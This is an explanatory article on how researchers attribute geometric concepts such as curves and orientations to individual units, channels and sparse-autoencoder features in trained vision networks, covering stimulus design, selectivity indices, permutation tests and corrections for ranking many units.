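# Attributing geometric concepts to individual units in trained neural networks

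## What it means to say that a unit detects a shape

A concept attribution is the claim that one quantity inside a trained neural network responds to one concept, such as the claim that neuron 379 of some layer detects curves. (The field also uses "attribution" for methods that trace an output back to the input pixels behind it.) Geometric concepts are well suited to testing such claims because an experimenter can draw them. A line, an arc, an angle or a circle can be specified by a few numbers, such as position, length and orientation, and a computer can vary one of these while holding the others fixed, which is not possible with a concept like "dog". These shapes are called geometric primitives. The usual experiment shows a network many drawings of them, records how strongly each internal unit responds, and ranks the units by how well they single out the concept. Whether the top-ranked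 unit "detects" the concept depends on what "detects" means, and the word implies more than it first appears to.

### Activations, layers and receptive fields

The input to an image network is a grid of numbers giving the brightness of each pixel in red, green and blue. The first layer computes new numbers, called activations, from these, and each later layer takes the previous layer's activations as input. In the simplest case, each activation is a weighted sum of the layer's inputs plus a constant, passed through a fixed function called a nonlinearity. One example is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Training sets the weights through many small adjustments that bring the final output closer to the right answer on a large collection of labelled pictures. After that, the weights stay fixed and only the activations change from picture to picture.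 The training procedure does not specify a curve detector, so any that forms is a by-product of learning to distinguish categories such as dog breeds and kitchenware.

In *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network*, Pospisil, Pasupathy and Bair (2018) count over 1.5 million units in the eight layers of AlexNet, an early and much-studied image classifier. The vast majority are copies that apply the same weights at different positions. The first layer has 96 kernels, which are patterns of weights 11 pixels square, and the network applies each kernel at every point of a 55 by 55 grid, so the layer has 290,400 units but only 96 distinct kinds. Networks with this design are called convolutional, and the units that share a kernel form a channel. A "curve detector" in a convolutional network is therefore usually a channel, with one copy of the detector at every position. Excluding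 the copies left Pospisil and colleagues with 22,096 distinct units to study.

The part of the image that can affect a unit is its receptive field. In AlexNet's first layer it is 11 pixels wide. It widens through the convolutional layers, because each unit takes input from a neighbourhood of units in the layer below, and in the last three layers it covers the whole picture. This matters for labels because a unit whose field covers only a stretch of a plate's rim cannot distinguish the plate from anything else with the same curve. Vision transformers, a newer design, largely lack this gradual widening. They cut the picture into square patches and, as Mohan, Naganoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *IRIS*, mix information across the whole image from the first layer.

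### Three things called a unit

The plainest unit is a neuron, a single number that comes out of a nonlinearity. Transformers have neurons too, but they also have something that looks like a list of neurons and isn't. For each patch of the image (or each word, in a language model) the network keeps a running vector of numbers, the residual stream. Every layer takes this vector in, computes something from it and adds the result back. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write one layer as

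$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the stream after layer $\ell$. $\mathrm{Attn}_\ell$ is the attention step, which moves information between patches, and $h'_\ell$ is the stream after attention has added its output. $\mathrm{MLP}_\ell$ is a small network that works on each patch separately, and its hidden layer contains ordinary neurons. The stream contains only coordinates, which are its numbered entries.

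*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives a reason for caution about testing entry 7 of the stream for curves as one would test a neuron. The stream has no privileged basis, meaning that nothing in the computation singles out one set of axes for reading off its entries. Suppose someone rotates the stream, replacing $h$ with $Rh$ throughout, and adjusts every matrix that takes the stream as input or adds to it to compensate. The network's outputs stay the same, but entry 7 now holds a mixture of what all the entries held before.

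A nonlinearity such as ReLU removes the freedom to rotate the axes. ReLU turns the pair of activations $(1, -1)$ into $(1, 0)$. If we first rotate the pair anticlockwise by 45 degrees, it becomes $(\sqrt{2}, 0)$, which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives $(1, -1)$ instead. Because ReLU acts on each entry separately, the choice of axes changes what the network computes, so the axes are not arbitrary and form a "privileged basis". In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) typically reserve the word "neuron" for axes of this kind. They add that a privileged basis makes it sensible to ask whether a neuron matches a concept, but doesn't guarantee that any neuron will.

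In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) studied a language model whose residual stream has 1,280 coordinates. They found that 20 to 60 coordinates in a typical layer reached extreme values, which should not happen if all axes are alike, as the theory predicts. When they rotated a version of the model with a simplified normalisation step, its performance barely changed. They tentatively attribute the extreme values to Adam, a common training algorithm that rescales its updates one coordinate at a time. A coordinate may therefore stand out for reasons unrelated to what it represents.

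If concepts lie along arbitrary directions, someone has to find the directions. The most common tool is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that learns to rebuild the activations of the first from a few ingredients at a time. It has an encoder and a decoder:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{in}}h + b_{\text{in}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{out}}z$$

The vector $h$ holds the $d$ activations to rebuild. The encoder multiplies it by a matrix $W_{\text{in}}$, adds a vector of constants $b_{\text{in}}$ and applies a nonlinearity $\sigma$, which yields the code $z$. The code is longer than $h$, usually by a whole-number factor that the experimenter chooses. The decoder multiplies $z$ by $W_{\text{out}}$ to get the reconstruction $\hat{h}$. Each column of $W_{\text{out}}$ is a direction in the space of activations, and the matching entry $z_i$ gives the strength with which that direction is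 present. A column together with its strength is a dictionary feature. Training looks for weights that make the following quantity small, on average over many activations:

$$\|h - \hat{h}\|_2^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1$$

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the sum of the sizes of the entries of $z$, weighted by $\lambda$, and it pushes most entries to zero. Trainers also typically hold each column of $W_{\text{out}}$ at length one. Otherwise training could shrink every $z_i$ and lengthen the columns to compensate, which would lower the penalty without making the code sparser.

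Some dictionary features are geometric. *How Vision Transformers Represent Position* (2026) describes SAEs trained on vision transformers that divide the image into a grid of 196 patches. In one model, a search found ten features selective for a row and ten selective for a column. Nine of each type covered a band one or two patches wide, and together these bands tiled the grid in order, much like a coordinate system.

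Mohan and colleagues measured responses to orientation in all three kinds of unit and relied mainly on dictionary features, which they consider the closest thing to a unit with a single meaning. They may well be right, but the network itself computes a neuron's value, whereas a dictionary feature belongs to a separate model of the network. The experimenter chooses both $\lambda$ and the length of $z$ for that model.

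### From oriented bars to artificial networks

Researchers tested how single cells in animals respond to shapes before they ran such tests on trained networks. In *Receptive Fields of Single Neurones in the Cat's Striate Cortex*, Hubel and Wiesel (1959) shone spots and slits of light into the eyes of 24 anaesthetised cats and recorded from several hundred single cells in the visual cortex. They based their findings on 45 of these cells, each observed for two to nine hours. They used "receptive field", a term from Hartline's 1938 work on the retina, to mean the area of the retina from which light could influence a cell's firing. One cell fired strongly for a narrow vertical slit but not at all for a horizontal one or for a round spot that covered the whole field. A map of the field explained these responses. Light on a central upright strip excited the cell, and light on either side of the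 strip inhibited it. The vertical slit stayed inside the strip, while the horizontal slit fell mostly on the inhibitory areas beside it.

*Evolution of Ideas on the Primary Visual Cortex, 1955-1978*, Hubel's Nobel lecture (Hubel, 1981), describes how he and Wiesel first found an orientation-selective cell. They had spent hours on one cell with little success when it suddenly began to fire rapidly as they inserted a glass slide with a black dot glued to it. The cell was responding to the faint, straight shadow that the edge of the slide cast on the retina, and it did so only when the shadow lay within a narrow range of orientations. With less care, they might have concluded that the cell detected dots. They still took months to convince themselves that the response was not an optical artefact, although Hubel thought that finding several cells with different preferred orientations in a single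 pass of the electrode should have convinced anyone.

Researchers soon found other cells that the term "line detector" described less well. "Complex" cells responded to a line of the right orientation anywhere in their receptive field, whereas "simple" cells also needed it in the right place. Some cells responded less as the line grew past a certain length, and a few stopped responding altogether, so the term was accurate for them only when the lines were short.

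Physiologists later assembled sets of shapes for areas further along the visual pathway, and in 2018 two groups showed such shapes to artificial networks. Pospisil and colleagues gave AlexNet the 362 shapes that earlier researchers had used on neurons in V4, a middle stage of the monkey visual system. *Representations of regular and irregular shapes by deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Kalfas, Vinken and Vogels, 2018) compared network units with neurons from a later stage, the inferotemporal cortex, on regular and irregular outlines. Artificial networks are much easier to study than animals because their responses carry no noise and the experimenter can read every unit, but these advantages don't settle what a response means.

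### Five claims in one sentence

The statement "this unit detects curves" combines several claims, and evidence for one may provide little support for the others. Research on the curve neurons of InceptionV1, an image classifier, distinguishes four: causality, generality, purity and family.

Causality means that the curve itself drives the unit, rather than something that tends to appear with curves. The black dot on Hubel's slide would have failed this test. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) gives the example of a unit that fires for a picture of a bird on a branch. We cannot tell from the picture alone whether the unit responded to the bird or the branch.

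Generality means that the unit responds to all sorts of curves, whether thick or thin, red or grey, tight or shallow. It comes in degrees, so calling a unit general is of little use without saying what range of curves was tested.

Purity, the claim that nothing unrelated drives the unit, is the hardest to establish because it also covers images nobody has tested. Researchers commonly look at the nine images that excite a unit most, but Nguyen and colleagues warn that those nine may show only one of several kinds of stimulus the unit prefers. Whether a unit counts as pure also depends on how its label is worded. They mention a unit in a version of AlexNet that responds to the faces of both people and lions, which makes it impure as a detector of human faces but not as a detector of faces in general.

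The family claim is that related units prefer the same shape at other orientations and together cover the full circle. A unit could detect upward curves flawlessly without having any such relatives, but the family is still evidence for the label. An accident of the stimuli might produce one odd unit, but it would be unlikely to produce an orderly set. A run of differently tuned cells impressed Hubel for much the same reason.

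A fifth claim is that the network uses the unit as a curve signal. The earlier claims don't establish this, because a unit could track curves perfectly while later layers make no use of its output or use it as a signal for something else. Barez and colleagues include a similar requirement in their definition of a feature, whose activation must both predict the concept and be causally relevant to it. Testing the claim requires interfering with the network, since recording responses alone can't provide causal evidence. *How Vision Transformers Represent Position* set the row and column features to zero and compared the effect with that of zeroing the same number of random features. The spatial structure of the activations depended on the row and column features in particular, which is decent evidence that the model relies on them for position.

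### A unit that fires for clock faces

Many of the photographs that most strongly activate one of InceptionV1's curve neurons show clocks. Anyone who saw only those photographs could reasonably call the neuron a clock detector. A clock has a round rim, short marks at right angles to the rim, hands that meet at an angle, and numerals, and any of these could be what activates the neuron.

One can test whether the curve or the rest of the clock causes the response by showing the neuron an arc with nothing around it, then a clock with a square rim. Drawn arcs alone produce very strong responses in this neuron, so it doesn't need a clock. The marks on a clock face complicate this result, because curve neurons in many networks respond somewhat more when short lines stick out from the curve at right angles. There is no settled explanation, though one guess is that the curves in photographs so often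 belong to dials with marks and wheels with spokes. If that guess is right, the unit responds most strongly to a curve with some clock-like detail.

Generality requires a curve detector to respond to the curves of plates, wheels and bent wire as well as those of clock dials. A unit that responded to dark arcs on pale dials but not to pale arcs on a dark ground would need a narrower label. Purity requires the unit to respond to little besides curves. A weak response to the angle between a clock's hands seems acceptable, because each side of an angle can line up with a stretch of a curve, so almost any mechanism that picks out curves will respond to it a little. A response to printed text as strong as the response to curves would count against the label.

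The rim of a clock is a full circle and so contains every orientation of curve, which gives the family claim a neat check. In a convolutional network, with a copy of each unit at every position, the channel for upper-left arcs should peak at the upper left of the rim and its relatives at other stretches. A true clock channel should peak once, somewhere near the middle. (This works only if the clock is larger than the receptive field.)

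The fifth claim can be false even when all the others are true. Suppose that later layers used the unit only as evidence for the category "wall clock". Zeroing it would make the network worse at recognising clocks but would not affect how well it recognises wheels and plates. The unit would pass every test of what activates it, and "this unit detects curves" would be true, but a poor guide to how the network uses the unit.

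If the unit had fired just as strongly for clocks and for dog fur, it would have been polysemantic, meaning that it responds strongly to two or more unrelated concepts. Such units are common. The essay *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists examples that several research groups found in vision models, as well as a study of a small language model whose neurons fired for 3.6 identifiable patterns on average.

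One proposed cause of polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions, so their directions overlap. Elhage, Hume and colleagues produced superposition in toy networks, but Barez and colleagues still consider it a hypothesis for large language models and note that polysemantic neurons can arise without it.

Concepts are entangled when the units or directions under study don't distinguish between them. Clocks and curves occur together in photographs, but they are entangled in the network only if the units still fail to tell them apart in drawings that show one without the other.

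## From controlled stimuli to a ranked list of units

A drawing of an arc with no clock around it separates the concept of an arc from that of a clock, but only for a single stimulus. Finding the units that respond to arcs in general takes hundreds or thousands of drawings and a score for ranking the units. Rafegas, Vanrell and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Trained CNNs by Indexing Neuron Selectivity*, proposed such scores to automate the search as networks grew too large to inspect by eye. The choices made at each step can change which units rank highest.

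### Rivals for an arc

A unit's high response to arcs is hard to interpret without knowing how it responds to other shapes. The most informative shapes to compare are those similar enough to arcs that they might activate an arc detector too. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) noticed that curve neurons respond partly to straight edges, so the neurons might have been responding to any shape at the right orientation. They could not test every possible shape, so they tested angles, along with a series of intermediate shapes that gradually turn an angle into an arc.

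A good comparison stimulus matches the target in everything except the concept. In *Integrative Characterization of the Topography of V4 Neural Codes*, Bian, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether the units of a network model of monkey V4 prefer solid-looking objects to flat ones. They rendered each object with shading, then filled the same outline with a uniform tone of the same average brightness. A unit might respond weakly to the uniform version only because it has no internal detail, so they added flat versions filled with noise or random blobs.

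### Crossing the properties

If an experimenter draws every arc with a thick line and every angle with a thin one, a unit that responds to the amount of ink will look like an arc detector. A crossed design prevents this by pairing every value of the property of interest with every value of each nuisance property, which is a property that shouldn't affect the unit's response if the label is right. For example, if arcs and angles both appear in the same three thicknesses and four colours, neither thickness nor colour can make a unit respond more to one shape than the other.

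The usual crossed battery for orientation consists of gratings, which are patterns of parallel light and dark stripes. Mohan and colleagues generated theirs from this formula:

$$\text{brightness} = c\, e^{-(s^2+t^2)/2\sigma^2}\cos(2\pi f s+\phi)$$

Here $s$ and $t$ are distances from the centre of the pattern, measured across the stripes and along them, so both axes turn with the orientation $\theta$. The cosine produces the stripes. The frequency $f$ sets how many fit across the image, and the phase $\phi$ sets where the light ones fall. The exponential fades the pattern out over a distance $\sigma$, and $c$ is the contrast, fixed at 1. The 720 gratings cover every combination of 36 orientations, four phases and five frequencies. Their stripes were kept coarse enough for the model's patches to sample them properly.

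Lima, Beyeler and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Neural Activity Prediction*, ran a similar battery on networks they had trained to predict the activity of cells in mouse visual cortex. The battery had 2,048 gratings, one for each combination of 16 orientations, 16 phases and eight frequencies.

Shapes are harder to cross with other properties. Pospisil and colleagues used 51 closed shapes at up to eight rotations. A full crossing would give 408 stimuli, but some rotations of symmetric shapes look identical, so the total is 362. With arcs, changing the curvature also changes the range of orientations, because a tightly curved arc contains more orientations than a shallow one. Cammarata and colleagues therefore swept orientation and radius together and plotted the response to every combination as a heat map. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) repeats the orientation sweep to compare neurons with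 dictionary features.

The experimenter also has to decide how finely to sample the angles. In *Robust quantification of orientation selectivity and direction selectivity*, Mazurek, Kager and Van Hooser (2014) simulated noisy cells with known tuning. Adding angles reduced the error much more than repeating each stimulus, which helped only modestly. For selectivity to the direction of movement, they set the minimum at 45-degree steps with eight repeats, or 22.5-degree steps with four. A network's responses have no noise, so the experimenter can skip the repeats and test more angles instead.

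### From many responses to one curve

Running the battery produces a response for every unit at every position, orientation, phase and frequency. The experimenter usually wants a tuning curve, which plots response against orientation alone, so they have to pool over position, phase and frequency.

Mohan and colleagues averaged each unit's response over all the patches of the image. This suits gratings, which cover much of the picture, but can mislead when the stimulus is small. In a model with 196 patches, a unit that responds at 10 in the one patch containing an arc and at 0 elsewhere averages about 0.05. A unit that responds at 0.1 in every patch, with or without an arc, would outrank it. Taking the maximum over patches avoids this dilution but can rank a unit highly because of a stray peak. Pospisil and colleagues avoided the choice by centring each shape on the copy of the unit in the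 middle of the grid. Bian and colleagues centred each of their two-dimensional shapes and textures on the unit's estimated receptive field and scaled it to fit.

Phase needs different treatment because averaging over it can erase the tuning of a unit that behaves like a simple cell. *Learning receptive field properties of complex cells in V1* explains that simple cells are selective for phase, while complex cells largely are not. If a unit computes a weighted sum of pixels, shifting the grating by half a cycle reverses the sign of its response. Its responses to four evenly spaced phases at its best orientation might be 10, 0, −10 and 0, which average to zero, the same as at every other orientation.

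Mohan and colleagues instead squared the responses, averaged the squares and took the root:

$$\bar r_u(\theta,f)=\left(\frac{r_1^2+r_2^2+r_3^2+r_4^2}{4}\right)^{1/2}$$

Here $r_1$ to $r_4$ are the responses of unit $u$ to the four phases of a grating with orientation $\theta$ and frequency $f$. The responses 10, 0, −10 and 0 now give 7.07. If the unit's preferred phase is halfway between two of the sampled phases, its responses are 7.07, 7.07, −7.07 and −7.07, which also give 7.07. The results match because the squares of the sine and cosine of the same angle add up to one.

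The method comes from the energy model of complex cells, which *Orientation selectivity properties for integrated affine quasi quadrature models of complex cells* credits to Adelson and Bergen and to Heeger. In that model, the cell itself combines the squared outputs of paired filters. In the network experiment, the experimenter does the squaring afterward, so the pooled curve appears independent of phase even if the unit's response depends on it. Squaring also discards the sign, so if an orientation suppresses a unit strongly below zero, the unit scores as if that orientation excited it. This can happen with coordinates of the residual stream, but not with dictionary features that come out of a ReLU, which cannot be negative.

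Lima and colleagues averaged responses over phase and measured sensitivity to phase separately. At each unit's best orientation and frequency, they measured how strongly the response rises and falls over one cycle of phase, then divided this by the size of the mean response. This ratio, called F1/F0, is near zero for a unit whose response barely depends on phase. It is very large for the weighted-sum unit above, whose mean response is zero.

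Mohan and colleagues kept the frequency at which each unit looked most selective, while Lima and colleagues averaged over all eight frequencies. Averaging can flatten the orientation tuning curve of a unit that prefers vertical stripes when they are coarse and horizontal ones when they are fine. Picking the best frequency preserves such tuning, but it gives every unit five chances to look selective, and the significance test has to account for that.

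Some units barely respond to anything in the battery. Pospisil and colleagues found that 13 per cent of the AlexNet units they studied did not respond to any shape, and another 7 per cent responded to only one shape at one rotation. They excluded units whose responses were sparser than those of real V4 cells. Lima and colleagues required only that a unit's responses vary by more than a millionth, a very loose limit that removes units whose apparent tuning is rounding error.

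### Scoring a shape against its rivals

The simplest score is the raw mean, $m_u(\text{arc})$, the unit's average response to all the arcs in the battery. Units differ in scale, though, and one whose activations run into the hundreds will beat one whose activations stay below 1. Cammarata and colleagues express responses to drawn curves in standard deviations of the unit's activation on ordinary photographs:

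$$z_u = \frac{m_u(\text{arc})-\mu_u}{\sigma_u}$$

where $\mu_u$ and $\sigma_u$ are the mean and standard deviation over the photographs. These numbers do not have their textbook meaning, because activations rarely follow a bell curve. The positive activations of the curve neuron that Cammarata and colleagues studied most closely follow a roughly exponential distribution. In a purely exponential distribution, about one value in 400 lies five standard deviations above the mean, against one in 3.5 million under a bell curve. Sparse units get even larger scores. A dictionary feature that takes the value 1 on one photograph in 10,000 and 0 on the rest has a standard deviation of 0.01, so any drawing that brings it to its usual strength scores about 100.

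Neither score takes the rivals into account. The table below uses invented numbers to show what difference the rivals make. After the unit's name, the first three columns give mean responses and the last three give scores for arcs.

| Unit | Arc | Angle | Line | Margin over best rival | Contrast with best rival | Contrast with mean rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 9 | 8 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
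| B | 6 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| C | 7 | 0 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |

A ranks first and B last by raw response to arcs. The margin is the response to arcs minus the response to the strongest rival. B ranks first by margin, with 5, against 1 for A and 0 for C. B is the better candidate for an arc detector, since A responds to almost any stroke. But the margin depends on the scale of a unit's responses. If all of A's responses were ten times larger, its margin would be 10 and it would rank above B without being any more selective.

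Dividing by the larger response removes the dependence on scale. Bian and colleagues used an index of this form, taken from earlier work on V4, to compare solid with flat objects. For arcs it becomes

$$\frac{m_u(\text{arc})-\max_{c\neq\text{arc}} m_u(c)}{\max\big(m_u(\text{arc}),\,\max_{c\neq\text{arc}} m_u(c)\big)}$$

It runs from −1 to 1 when responses are not negative. A more common index in work on neural networks compares the best class with the mean of all the others. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) adapted it from neuroscience:

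$$\frac{\mu_{\max}-\mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max}+\mu_{-\max}}$$

Here $\mu_{\max}$ is the mean response to the best class and $\mu_{-\max}$ is the mean over the remaining classes. The last column of the table applies the formula with arcs as the best class. Unit C gets 0.33 even though it responds to lines exactly as strongly as to arcs, because it does not respond to angles, which halves the average over the other two classes. With twenty other classes instead of two, a strong response to one of them would hardly affect the score. The same paper points out a different weakness: a unit with a little information about every class gets a low value. It therefore repeats its analyses with mutual information, which also picks up units informative about several classes.

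Ratios are unreliable for weak units. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) adds $10^{-7}$ to the denominator so that a dead unit, whose responses are all zero, scores 0 instead of causing a division by zero. But a unit that responds to arcs at 0.002 and to nothing else still scores very close to 1, ahead of B, so a ranking by ratio also needs a minimum response.

The choice of which responses to average also matters. To compare textures with shapes, Bian and colleagues averaged only the responses above zero. By that rule, a unit that responds at 10 to one shape out of 225 and at 0 to the rest has a mean of 10, while an ordinary average would give 0.04. An ordinary average can also hide a unit's dependence on colour. Unit B's mean of 6 might come from a steady 6, or from 12 on black arcs and 0 on white ones, and only in the first case should it be called an "arc detector" without mentioning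 colour. Reporting the lowest score across the nuisance settings alongside the mean would distinguish the two cases.

### Scoring orientation

An orientation can't be compared with a short list of alternatives, because every other angle is an alternative. Physiologists traditionally take the difference between the largest response and the response at right angles to it, then divide by the largest response. Mazurek and colleagues showed that this index is unreliable for weakly selective cells. When they simulated a cell with no preference and added noise, they got an index of 0.58 instead of 0. The calculation treats whichever angle gave the largest response as the preferred one, so noise tends to inflate the index.

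They recommend an index that uses the whole curve, and Mohan and colleagues adopted it as the vector orientation selectivity index (OSI):

$$\mathrm{OSI}_u=\frac{\left|\sum_k \tilde r_u(\theta_k)\,e^{i2\theta_k}\right|}{\sum_k \tilde r_u(\theta_k)},\qquad \tilde r_u(\theta_k)=\bar r_u(\theta_k)-\min_j \bar r_u(\theta_j)$$

Each response is represented by an arrow whose length is the size of the response and whose direction is twice the orientation. The index is the length of the arrows' vector sum divided by their total length. The angle is doubled because a line rotated by 180 degrees is the same line, so 0 and 180 degrees must give the same direction. An arc rotated by 180 degrees opens the opposite way, so a sweep of arcs needs $\theta$ instead of $2\theta$. Mazurek and colleagues use $\theta$ for the direction of movement.

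An invented unit has responses of 8, 4, 0 and 4 at 0, 45, 90 and 135 degrees. Its arrows point right, up, left and down. The two 4s cancel, leaving a length of 8 out of a total of 16, so the OSI is 0.5. If the responses are instead 8, 0, 8 and 0, the two 8s cancel and the OSI is 0. This second unit is still selective, since it responds to horizontal and vertical lines but not to diagonals. It might be useful for finding crosses or the corners of boxes, but a ranking by OSI would put it at the bottom. With $4\theta$ in the exponent, the second unit would score 1 and the first 0, so an experimenter can find units that respond to crosses, but has to think of looking for them beforehand.

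The OSI reaches 1 only if the unit responds to a single sampled orientation, so it depends on both the strength and the sharpness of the preference. The traditional index, by contrast, is 1 for responses of 8, 4, 0 and 4 and also for responses of 8, 0, 0 and 0.

Subtracting the smallest response keeps the index between 0 and 1. Negative responses can otherwise push it above 1. *Visual Experience Regulates the Intrinsic Excitability of Visual Cortical Neurons* reports this for 3 of 111 cells and caps their values at 1. But the subtraction also removes the baseline. A unit with responses of 108, 104, 100 and 104 has the same OSI as the first invented unit, 0.5, though its activity hardly depends on orientation. Without the subtraction, its OSI would be 0.02. A high OSI therefore describes the shape of the tuning curve and has to be read together with the curve's height.

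Tuning bandwidth measures sharpness on its own. Mohan and colleagues fitted each selective unit's curve with a smooth bump on a circle, called a von Mises function:

$$r(\theta)=b+A\exp\big(\kappa[\cos 2(\theta-\theta_{\text{pref}})-1]\big)$$

Here $b$ is the floor, $A$ the height above it, $\theta_{\text{pref}}$ the preferred orientation and $\kappa$ the sharpness. The bandwidth is the angle at which the response above the floor has fallen by half. Setting the exponential to one half and solving gives

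$$\mathrm{HWHM}=\tfrac12\arccos\!\left(1-\frac{\ln 2}{\kappa}\right)$$

where HWHM stands for half-width at half-maximum. A $\kappa$ of 2 gives about 25 degrees. Mohan and colleagues treat the formula as valid only when $\kappa$ is at least $\ln 2$, or 0.69, and assign 90 degrees to anything flatter. In fact it holds down to half that value. Their rule therefore records some half-widths between 45 and 90 degrees as 90, though they say that such flat curves are rare.

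Mazurek and colleagues found that an unconstrained fit could produce an implausibly narrow peak that passed through just two data points, so they based the minimum width on the spacing of the angles. They also report widths only for cells that have first passed a selectivity test.

### What ranking does to the scores

A unit's score on a finite set of drawings reflects both its real preference and accidental details of the drawings, such as how a stroke falls on the pixel grid. Cammarata and colleagues found that barely perceptible changes to a drawn curve could move a neuron's activation by several standard deviations.

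Ranking units by score favors those that scored high by chance. If 10,000 units have no preference for arcs and their scores follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 1, the highest score will be about 3.9 on average. That score would be remarkable for a single unit chosen in advance, but it is expected for the highest of 10,000. If the experimenter measures the top unit again on unrelated drawings, its expected score is zero. Even when some units do prefer arcs, the top score is still biased upward, because the unit that ranks first has probably had some luck as well.

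Statisticians call the mistake circular analysis or double dipping, which *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* describes as using the same data first to choose what to test and then to test it. A simulation in *Promises, Pitfalls, and Basic Guidelines for Applying Machine Learning Classifiers* generated 20,000 random numbers for each of 160 samples and divided the samples into two classes unrelated to the numbers. Choosing the most discriminating features from all the data before splitting off a test set gave a classifier that was right 91 per cent of the time. Choosing them from the training data alone gave between 45 and 56 per cent, no better than guessing.

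### Shuffled responses as a yardstick

A positive OSI is not enough to show selectivity because, as Mazurek and colleagues explain, any variation across angles makes the index positive, whatever its cause. Their test for selectivity compares repeated presentations of the same stimulus, but a network without noise responds identically to each. A permutation test instead builds the benchmark from the unit's own responses. *Linear and nonlinear chromatic integration in the mouse retina* describes a standard version for direction selectivity, which shuffles a cell's responses across all the angles 1,000 times, recomputes the index each time and counts how often the shuffled value matches the real one.

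The ordinary version is too lenient when the experimenter has already picked each unit's best frequency. If an unselective unit has a 5 per cent chance of passing at one frequency, its chance of passing at one or more of five is $1-0.95^5$, or 23 per cent, assuming the five are independent. Mohan and colleagues therefore repeat the selection inside the shuffle. In each round $b$, they shuffle the orientation labels on all five frequency curves, compute an OSI for each and keep the largest:

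$$\mathrm{OSI}^{(b)}_{\text{null}}=\max_f\,\mathrm{OSI}\big(\pi_b(\bar r_u(\cdot,f))\big)$$

where $\pi_b$ is the shuffle. After $B$ rounds, the p-value is

$$p_u=\frac{1+\#\{b:\mathrm{OSI}^{(b)}_{\text{null}}\ge \mathrm{OSI}_u\}}{B+1}$$

The symbol # denotes the number of rounds in which the shuffled value was at least as large as the real one. A unit counts as selective if $p_u$ is below 0.05. The best of the five frequencies is picked for the shuffled curves too, so picking it for the real curve no longer gives an advantage.

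The test needs many angles. For the invented unit with responses of 8, 4, 0 and 4, a shuffle reproduces the OSI of 0.5 whenever the 8 and the 0 land at right angles, which happens one time in three. Its p-value therefore cannot fall much below 0.33, however many shuffles are run. With 36 angles, there are far more arrangements, so small p-values become possible.

With that many angles, however, a unit can pass easily. Neighbouring orientations produce similar images and so tend to get similar responses, while shuffling turns a smooth curve into a jagged one. Almost any smooth curve with a single hump will beat its shuffled versions, even if the hump is tiny. A pass is evidence that the response varies with orientation in an orderly way, but not that the variation is large or that training produced it.

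Pospisil and colleagues fitted each unit's responses to the 362 shapes with a model of tuning to boundary curvature. In a related check, they shuffled each unit's responses across the shapes to see whether the model could fit any set of numbers. The correlation between model and response was above 0.07 for 99 per cent of units before shuffling and below 0.07 for 99 per cent afterwards.

### Correcting for the number of units

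The permutation test accounts for the choice among five frequencies but not for the choice among thousands of units. At a threshold of 0.05, about one in twenty unselective units will pass. Mohan and colleagues trained dictionaries of 2,048 features, so about 102 features in each would count as selective even if none were. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to single out one feature and call it an orientation detector. It matters less for their main use of the test, which is to compare the fraction of selective units between layers and models, as long as the baseline is taken to be 5 per cent rather than zero.

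The crudest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. For 10,000 units, a threshold of 0.05 becomes 0.000005. With $B$ shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is $1/(B+1)$, so each unit needs about 200,000 shuffles before it can pass.

*In Search of Grandmother Cells* (2026) uses this correction on neurons in models of tabular data, and tests each neuron-concept pair in two ways. The first test compares the neuron with all other neurons on the same concept and converts its score into a surprisal, which is larger for rarer scores. The second finds what share of the neuron's total surprisal belongs to that concept. If no neuron were specially linked to a concept, the probability of a share of at least $s$ among $C$ concepts would be $(1-s)^{C-1}$. With ten concepts, a share of at least one half would occur by chance about twice in a thousand tries.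 The formula assumes that a neuron's scores on different concepts are independent. This is doubtful for geometric primitives, since a unit that responds to arcs will usually also respond to circles, which are made of arcs.

A less severe approach limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the units that pass. If all 2,000 of a network's selective units pass, along with 500 of its 10,000 unselective ones, a fifth of the 2,500 units that pass are false positives. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) controls this rate for dictionary features of a language model by using knockoffs, which are artificial copies that have the same correlations with one another as the original features but carry no extra information about the outcome. To pass, a feature has to score higher than its copy by a set amount. About 25 per cent of the highly active features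 in one layer passed. The paper describes the other 75 per cent as noise or spurious correlation, but the method doesn't support so strong a claim, because a feature that is weakly related to the outcome can also fail.

### Fresh drawings

The most direct way to avoid selecting a unit that ranks first by chance is to choose units on one set of drawings and score them on another. Because the network is deterministic, the second set has to differ in content, and the nuisance properties are the natural ones to change. Lima and colleagues built such a set to test linear readouts, simple classifiers trained to identify a grating's orientation from the activations. The training gratings had spatial frequencies of 0.02, 0.06, 0.10, 0.14 and 0.18 cycles per pixel, and the test gratings 0.04, 0.08, 0.12, 0.16 and 0.20. The test gratings also had a lower range of contrasts, more noise and more blur.

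The same design works for single units. An experimenter could rank units on dark arcs of three radii, then score the top twenty on pale arcs of other radii and thicknesses, with angles and lines redrawn to match. The correction for multiple tests then has to cover twenty units instead of 10,000. It is still needed, because if none of the twenty were selective, we would expect one to pass an uncorrected threshold of 0.05 by chance. Testing on new drawings also doesn't reveal a flaw that both sets share. If the arcs are longer than the lines in both sets, a unit that responds to length will pass both tests.

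## Drawn curves, angles and closed shapes shown to convolutional networks

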